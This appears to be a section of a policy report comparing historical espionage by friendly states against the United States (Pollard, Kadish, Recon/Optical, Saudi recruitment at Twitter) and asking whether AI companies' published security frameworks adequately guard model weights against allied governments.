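Country B and a South Korean case allow a comparison between Israel and treaty allies. Robert Kim, a Korean-born American who was a Navy computer specialist, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing classified documents to South Korea. Clarke writes that the U.S.-South Korean alliance continued largely undisturbed.

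| Case | Need | Request refused or supply cut off | Access | What it cost the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollard | Intelligence on hostile neighbours | Partly, on Pollard's account | Navy analyst | A temporary breach |
| Kadish | Another country's F-15s; nuclear purpose unclear | No known request | Army engineer | Very little |
| Recon/Optical | A long-range camera | No, the firm was supplying it | Visiting officers | $3 million |
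| Country B | Better and cheaper arms to export | Not known | Recruits in three firms' offices | Not known |
| Robert Kim | Not known | Not known | Navy specialist | Very little |

Legitimate access appears in every case. The consequences for the state were minor in every case where they are known, although only Pollard's file contains evidence of what the thieves expected beforehand. There is little support for refusal in the strict sense as an explanation, since none of the five cases contains a clear example of it. The 1967 embargo therefore looks more like a circumstance that made one theft urgent than a general cause of theft among friendly states. A friendly state may steal technology it could have bought because the price is too high, because it wants to make the technology itself, or because it does not want to depend on the seller.

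Need is also a loosely defined condition. Israel in 1968 wanted to keep its air force flying, whereas Country B wanted to sell more weapons. If both motives count as need, almost any country with an arms industry meets the condition, and need no longer helps predict which of them will steal.

The four conditions do not explain why Cooper's Countries B and C differed. He described their motives as similar, and neither had much to fear from Washington, yet C's intelligence service did less for its industry than B's. The most likely explanation is that B's leaders had decided to use their spies in this way and C's mostly had not. Israel made that decision when it founded LAKAM. A government's willingness to organise such work, and to keep paying for it in quiet years, should be a fifth condition.

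Israel was partly a special case. Its fear and isolation made theft more valuable to it, and sympathy for it made insiders easier to find. But other friendly states stole with much less excuse, so a supplier that worries only about desperate customers will overlook some of the states that steal.

### The cases that stay hidden

All of these conclusions depend on thefts that somebody detected and made public. Suppose that two friendly states each carry out twenty thefts in a decade. The victim detects two by the first state and eight by the second, and makes half of each state's detected thefts public. Readers will know of one theft by the first state and four by the second, and will conclude that the second is four times as aggressive, when the first was only better at avoiding detection.

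Between 1986 and 2007, a count of Yagur's American agents based on court records would have included only Pollard, although Kadish had been supplying Yagur for years before Pollard started. The public record does not show whether investigators failed to notice Kadish, which would mean that detection was poor, or knew about him and kept quiet, which would mean that disclosure was selective.

Governments are probably more selective about disclosing espionage by friends than by enemies. In the 1980s the Customs Service intercepted Israeli agents suspected of plotting to export American cluster bomb technology. Clarke writes that the State Department persuaded the Justice Department not to prosecute, despite abundant evidence. That case reached the newspapers, but others like it may not have. Convictions are therefore likely to understate theft by friendly states in particular.

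It is also possible to overcount, because some accusations are wrong or unfair. In 1998, Clarke reported that, according to an FBI affidavit, David Tenenbaum, a civilian engineer with the Army's tank command, had admitted giving classified information to Israeli liaison officers. A later official review concluded that security officials had treated him improperly and that his religion had been a factor. A count that treats every published suspicion as a theft will include cases like his, most often for the country that investigators already distrust.

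The lists also depend on who compiled them. The GAO and the National Counterintelligence Center counted espionage against the United States, which had the most technology to steal and more open records than most countries. They had no reason to list what American agencies took from friendly states. A French or Swedish list of economic spies might well include the United States.

The counterintelligence center's most precise figure was that its twelve countries accounted for 90 percent of economic collection against the United States. This can only mean 90 percent of the collection that American agencies knew about or suspected, because nobody can count thefts that went unnoticed.

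The same problem limits what can be concluded about the four conditions, because all the cases used to test them are thefts or alleged thefts. A sound test would also need cases in which a friendly state had a pressing need, a willing insider and little to fear, and still did not steal, but such restraint leaves almost no trace. Country E may be an example, but American officials could say only that they had no indication that it was targeting the United States, and the same could be true of a country that had stolen without being detected.

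Known cases are also likely to involve the more careless agents. Pollard drew his supervisor's attention by handling large amounts of material on the Middle East when his job concerned North America and the Caribbean. A more patient agent who took only material his job required him to handle might never have been caught, and his methods would be missing from the record. The known cases show that such thefts happen, including between treaty allies, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

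## Whether AI companies should defend against friendly states

An AI company's most valuable secrets include its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model. Anyone who copies them and has enough computer chips can run the model without the company's permission or most of its safeguards. American experience since the 1960s suggests that some of the people who try to steal the weights will work for friendly governments.

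Four of the largest American AI developers have published policies on severe risks from their models: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Each covers the security of the model weights. None names a country as a threat, so the policies as published are not limited to adversaries, chiefly China and Russia. But several kinds of attack that friendly states have used in the past are missing from these policies or get little attention.

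### Whom the companies expect

A threat model is a defender's statement of who may attack, with what means and for what purpose. The four companies describe attackers in different ways:

| Company | How it describes attackers | What it excludes or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By skill and resources, up to teams backed by "top-tier states" | Its ASL-3 security standard excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state |
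| Google | By skill and resources, on RAND's scale | It recommends no special protection against well-resourced states for most dangerous capabilities |
| Meta | State and non-state, high-skill and low-skill, internal and external | At its highest risk level, it promises only what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| OpenAI | Mostly by listing controls, without grading attackers | Not stated |

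Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers its security standard excludes. It released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The test under its policy that year was whether the model's weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". The standard also covered state hackers who attacked many targets at once with ordinary methods, but not a state programme aimed specifically at Anthropic.

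That same month Anthropic also narrowed the standard. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The new exclusion would clearly cover an insider like Frauenknecht.

Anthropic's reason for this was that, at that level of capability, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of stealing the model. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. But a state that steals a model to help its own industry or intelligence service may cause no catastrophe, so a policy designed to prevent catastrophes gives such a theft little weight, whichever state commits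 it.

Google also sets its level of security according to the harm it expects from a model. For models that could help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, arguing that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be good at stealing one. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it concedes that well-resourced states might be interested, but considers stronger security probably not worth the loss of innovation because automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm.

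The companies do more than these policies describe. Google notes that its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends, and any company has commercial reasons to guard its trade secrets. The policies are therefore better evidence of which attackers the companies have publicly promised to stop than of which ones they could stop.

OpenAI's silence is harder to interpret because it describes its framework as a public summary of a fuller document required under the European Union's code of practice for AI, and the fuller version may well describe attackers. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic reviewing a related OpenAI policy in 2025 asked the company to discuss which actors it planned to withstand and which it did not. OpenAI was preparing another version of that policy in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls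 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so it had an opportunity to add that discussion.

### RAND's five levels

The practice of grading defences by the attacker's capability comes largely from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. It describes five classes of attacker and a matching security level for each. A company at a given level should be able to stop most attempts by the matching class of attacker.

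| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
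| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also suggested measures for each level. Google adopts the goals but not the measures, and quotes RAND's warning that the list is not a complete standard. It has added a "Security Level 2+", with insider-risk teams, background checks and tests that simulate well-resourced attackers. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. It recommends level 4 for a model that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost, but only if the whole industry adopts that level.

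Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with level 4 when AI can replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It also recommends that companies guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic addresses these recommendations to the industry and does not promise to meet them on its own.

On this scale, the operations of the 1960s were mid-sized. Israel paid Frauenknecht $200,000, nearly $2 million in today's money, and seems to have needed only a few officers and couriers for about a year. That puts the operation somewhere between levels 3 and 4. The visiting officers who copied Recon/Optical's papers cost Israel even less. A company can stop thefts like these without being able to stop the best-funded intelligence operation in the world.

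The scale also gives no reason to exempt friendly states. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, ranked fifteen countries by their power in cyberspace and put Britain, France, Israel, Canada and Australia in the same tier as China and Russia. Defences that would stop a standard operation by Russia should also stop one by France.

A defender who grades attackers by capability still has to guess what each state wants, because levels 4 and 5 differ largely in how much effort a state will make. China might give the theft of a leading model top priority. Britain probably would not, since it can pay to use the same model and would risk a great deal by stealing it.

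### Three positions

One position is that AI companies should defend against friendly states as much as against adversaries. No company says this explicitly, but Anthropic comes close when it recommends that developers of the most capable models defend against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Under this rule, developers inside the regime would still treat a treaty ally outside it as a threat to their model weights, but would not have to treat a rival inside it as one. Anthropic's reason is the danger of an unsafe model, but the rule would also protect a company from an ally that stole for profit.

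The opposing position is that companies should use their limited resources to defend against China and Russia first. The American government came closest to adopting it in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule favoured eighteen allies and partners, capped chip exports to most other countries and kept the tightest restrictions for adversaries. Israel and Switzerland were not among the eighteen. That May, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. Anthropic also distinguishes by country when it sells access, and in September 2025 it barred majority Chinese-owned firms from using its services, wherever they operated.

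The evidence for defending against adversaries first is fairly strong. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets to benefit China. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models, though not the model weights. A security team that can hire only one more investigator would reasonably assign that person to threats from adversaries.

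A third answer is that grading by capability already covers both friends and adversaries, so a company does not need to choose between them. Google and Anthropic both work largely this way. A company with customers in many countries can then avoid publishing a list of governments it distrusts. The approach also protects a company that misjudges which governments are friendly.

Grading states by capability works less well when a friendly state has better access than its technical skill would suggest. A country with mediocre hackers might own the building where a model runs, send staff to a joint project or have an official testing partnership. Any of these would put its people past defences that a more capable adversary would have to break through. Capability alone would have been a poor guide to the danger posed by Recon/Optical's Israeli visitors.

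An ally may do less harm with a stolen model than a rival would, because it is less likely to use the model against the country where it was made. But China or Russia could then try to steal the ally's copy, which might be less well protected than the original. American officials already worried in the 1990s about technology passing through allies to third countries. A company that dismisses theft by an ally has to trust the ally's intentions, its security, and anyone it might later sell the technology to.

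### Whether friends have been refused

A friendly government that can pay to use the strongest AI models has less reason to steal them, though friendly states have sometimes stolen what they could have bought.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their models in most countries friendly to the United States, so friendly governments have had ordinary access to them. Some governments have had much closer access. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test Astra, its strongest model at the time. In September, The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A friendly state with such access has little need to steal a model just to find out what it can do.

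It is uncertain whether any friendly government asked for similar access in 2026 and was refused. OpenAI did not name the agencies it meant, but choosing some means leaving others out. A government that was left out would have only the version sold to everyone, which might come later and with the most dangerous abilities blocked. That would be a milder refusal than the French embargo, and it might never be stated explicitly. But a defence ministry that knew Britain had tested the unrestricted model could still feel that it had been refused something important.

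The weights are a different matter, because the companies generally do not sell a copy that the buyer can control. Google lets some customers run its Gemini models on equipment in their own buildings, cut off from the internet, but this does not give them an unrestricted copy. Meta has published the weights of some of its models, so nobody needs to steal those. Friendly governments can pay to use the strongest closed models but cannot own a copy, like an air force that can charter a fighter but not buy one.

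Friendly states may have a stronger motive to steal an AI model when they depend on a foreign company for it than when they are refused access. A government that rents a model can lose it if the company changes its terms or Washington changes its policy. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the report worried European officials who relied on American software. Some governments will respond by building their own models, which is lawful and increasingly practical, but others may decide that it is cheaper to steal a copy and keep it in reserve.

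### A theft that leaves nothing missing

The AEC's inspectors knew something was wrong at Apollo because 178 kilograms of uranium were missing. But copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a company would not discover the theft by checking that its files were intact.

In this respect, model weights resemble Frauenknecht's drawings more than uranium, although he had to move more than two tons of paper. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in a little over two hours.

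The size of the file does give the defender one advantage. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At a cap of one megabyte per second, the same terabyte would take more than eleven days to send out, which leaves much more time to detect the theft. At a tenth of that rate it would take almost four months. The limit slows thieves of any nationality who use the network, but it doesn't stop somebody from removing a drive from a data centre. A thief with enough access could also raise the limit or send the file out in pieces by several routes.

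Since there is no stock to count, the company must rely on records of who opened the weights and where data went. OpenAI lists detailed logging, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person among its controls. Such logs are better than the books the AEC relied on at NUMEC because machines create them automatically, but an administrator who can copy the weights may also be able to alter the log. Storing logs where the people they record cannot change them is at least as important as having logs at all.

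A company might also discover a theft when somebody uses the copy. If a foreign firm sold a model with the same quirks and mistakes, engineers could compare the two. But a foreign intelligence service could run the model on its own computers for years without showing the answers to outsiders. Nobody could recover a copied model the way Babcock & Wilcox recovered uranium from the pipes, because the thief could have made more copies.

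Copied weights lose value faster than uranium. A leading model may be ordinary a year later, and a single copy brings no updates. Google also expects much of the acceleration in AI research to come from models built into larger software systems, so the weights alone would give a thief only part of the benefit. A state that wanted to keep up would have to steal repeatedly or keep an insider in place. It would then be more likely to make a mistake, but a long-serving employee would also be more valuable to it than a clever hack.

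### Saudi Arabia and Twitter

In the best-documented case of a friendly state spying inside an American technology firm, Saudi agents recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to look up private information about users, including critics of the royal family. Saudi Arabia was then a close American partner, though the two countries had no defence treaty.

Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with media figures in the Middle East. Prosecutors said he received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Starting in May 2015, he looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts. The Saudi police had already sent Twitter emergency requests for information about the owners of at least 33 of them.

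Saudi Arabia requested user information from Twitter through a lawful channel but also recruited insiders there, which is relevant to the argument that friendly states will use lawful channels when they have them. An employee could search for any user without an official request, which would have required a reason and left a record, and which Twitter could have refused.

Twitter let both men see users' private data that neither needed for his job, and it apparently learned of the problem from Western intelligence officials rather than from its own monitoring. It confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, took his laptop and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Twitter then warned a few dozen users that a government might have targeted them.

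American prosecutors announced charges only in November 2019. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent and of other offences, and that December a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. American authorities could not arrest Alzabarah, and no Saudi official stood trial. Saudi Arabia and the United States maintained their relationship after the case, as Israel and the United States had after the Pollard case.

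The Twitter case is good evidence about the methods a friendly state might use, but weaker evidence about the theft of model weights. Saudi Arabia wanted to identify its critics, and the employees it recruited could read the data a few accounts at a time without attracting attention. Copying the weights of a leading model should be easier to detect, and fewer employees can do it. But AI companies also hold the kind of data the Saudis wanted, since people tell chatbots about their health, politics and private lives. A friendly state may well try to get users' conversations before it tries to steal the model.

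No case of a friendly state stealing the weights of a leading AI model is publicly known. This is somewhat reassuring, because companies and governments have been watching for such thefts more closely. But secret copying is among the hardest kinds of theft to notice, and a company or government that did notice might not disclose it. The main argument for taking friendly states seriously as a threat therefore still rests on an analogy with other industries and one clear example of recruitment at a social media company.

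### Which controls depend on the attacker

Much of the disagreement disappears when one looks at individual controls, since some work equally well against everybody and only the others require the company to consider who is asking.

| Control | Does the attacker's identity matter? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, approval by two people, limits on outgoing data | Hardly | They block the action, whoever attempts it |
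| Monitoring of unusual access | Hardly | It looks at behaviour |
| Staff vetting | Partly | A friend's recruit may have no suspicious contacts |
| Data centres abroad | Yes | The host state controls the ground, the police and often the local staff |
| Visitors | Yes | Friendly delegations receive more invitations |
| Partners and outside testers | Yes | The company gives them access on purpose |

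Vetting is the control people most often trust too much. OpenAI screens employees and contractors, and Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough against insider misuse at the capability levels it covers. Such checks are good at finding a false degree or a criminal record, but they are much less likely to find sympathy for a friendly country, which is lawful and common, so Frauenknecht would probably have passed them.

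Running a model in a foreign data centre resembles licensed production, because the weights have to be in the customer's country. A company may want to do this to answer requests there quickly and cheaply. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a large computing centre in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates, a friendly state without an American defence treaty. Encryption can protect weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Special hardware can do this inside a protected part of the chip, which makes theft considerably harder. However, a state with lasting physical access to the machines has far more opportunity to defeat this protection than a hacker abroad.

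A company can reduce this risk without accusing the host of anything. It can keep its newest model at home, control the decryption keys from there, and send its own staff to maintain the most sensitive machines. It should apply the same rules in every foreign centre, since local sympathies and foreign policy may change well within the building's lifetime.

Visitors and testing partners need a similar approach. Since visitors may misstate their jobs, as NUMEC's Israeli guests did, a company can require their names in advance, check them and keep visitors away from systems they have no reason to see. OpenAI planned to recommend security controls to outside partners running its riskier tests. Such controls are useful because a partner's computer can be the easiest place to attack a model, even if the partner is honest. Making them a condition of access would give more protection than recommending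 them.

The controls near the top of the table should cost the same whether or not a company defends against friendly states. Including friendly states adds a fairly small cost, mostly from the other controls. Treating all states alike is therefore easier to justify for technical controls than for investigators, who can watch only a limited number of people and should still start with the most likely threats.

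### Whether Washington would help

A company that suspects an ally of spying on it would need its own government's help for much of its response, because it cannot tap a foreign diplomat's telephone, expel an attaché or demand an explanation from a foreign ministry. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for the benefit of any foreign government, friendly or not. But a prosecution under that part of the law needs approval from senior Justice Department officials, who can consider the diplomatic consequences.

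The earlier cases suggest that the government would probably act against the employee but hesitate to act against the state. Intelligence officials warned Twitter, and prosecutors eventually brought a case, but Recon/Optical had to fight Israel largely on its own. A company should therefore expect a warning if the government knows something, but should not plan on the government recovering its losses.

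A government could have stronger reasons to react to AI theft than to earlier espionage by allies. If American leaders believe that AI will decide the balance of power, they may treat the theft of a leading model as they would the theft of a weapon design. They might also react in secret, by cutting off the ally's access to chips or intelligence. The history of NUMEC suggests that an administration with an important agreement to protect might instead prefer not to know about a theft. Much would depend on what Washington wanted from the ally at the time.

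The company might also prefer to keep quiet, because it could have customers, investors or a data centre in the country it suspected, and an accusation would reveal that its own security had failed. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal discussion forum. The New York Times reported the next year that executives had told employees but not the public or the FBI, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. A company that makes such judgments alone may misidentify the attacker, especially if a friendly state has hired someone who looks like a private criminal. It would be safer to report any serious attempt to steal the weights before deciding who was behind it.

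### What suspicion of a nationality costs

Distrusting employees from particular countries, a lesson some people draw from these cases, is a poor security measure because nationality is a very weak predictor of what an individual will do. It would also drive away people the companies need. In 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions had earned their first degrees at Chinese universities and 37 percent at American ones, according to the think tank MacroPolo.

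The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, is the best-studied example of the harm that security measures can do. Some of its cases involved real theft, but many of those against academics concerned undisclosed funding or contacts, and several collapsed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of those surveyed, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. People who felt most threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, the initiative was meant to keep knowledge in the country and may have encouraged some scientists to leave.

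The same suspicion also makes a company harder to protect from within. An employee whom a foreign service has approached, perhaps with threats against relatives, is one of a company's best sources of warning, but he is unlikely to report the approach if he expects to lose his job for it. The Army's unfair treatment of David Tenenbaum gave other employees in his position good reason to stay quiet.

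Twitter could have avoided most of its trouble without screening employees by national origin. A ban on Saudi engineers would have kept out Alzabarah but not Abouammo, who was American. Software that let employees open private data only when a task required it would have obstructed both.
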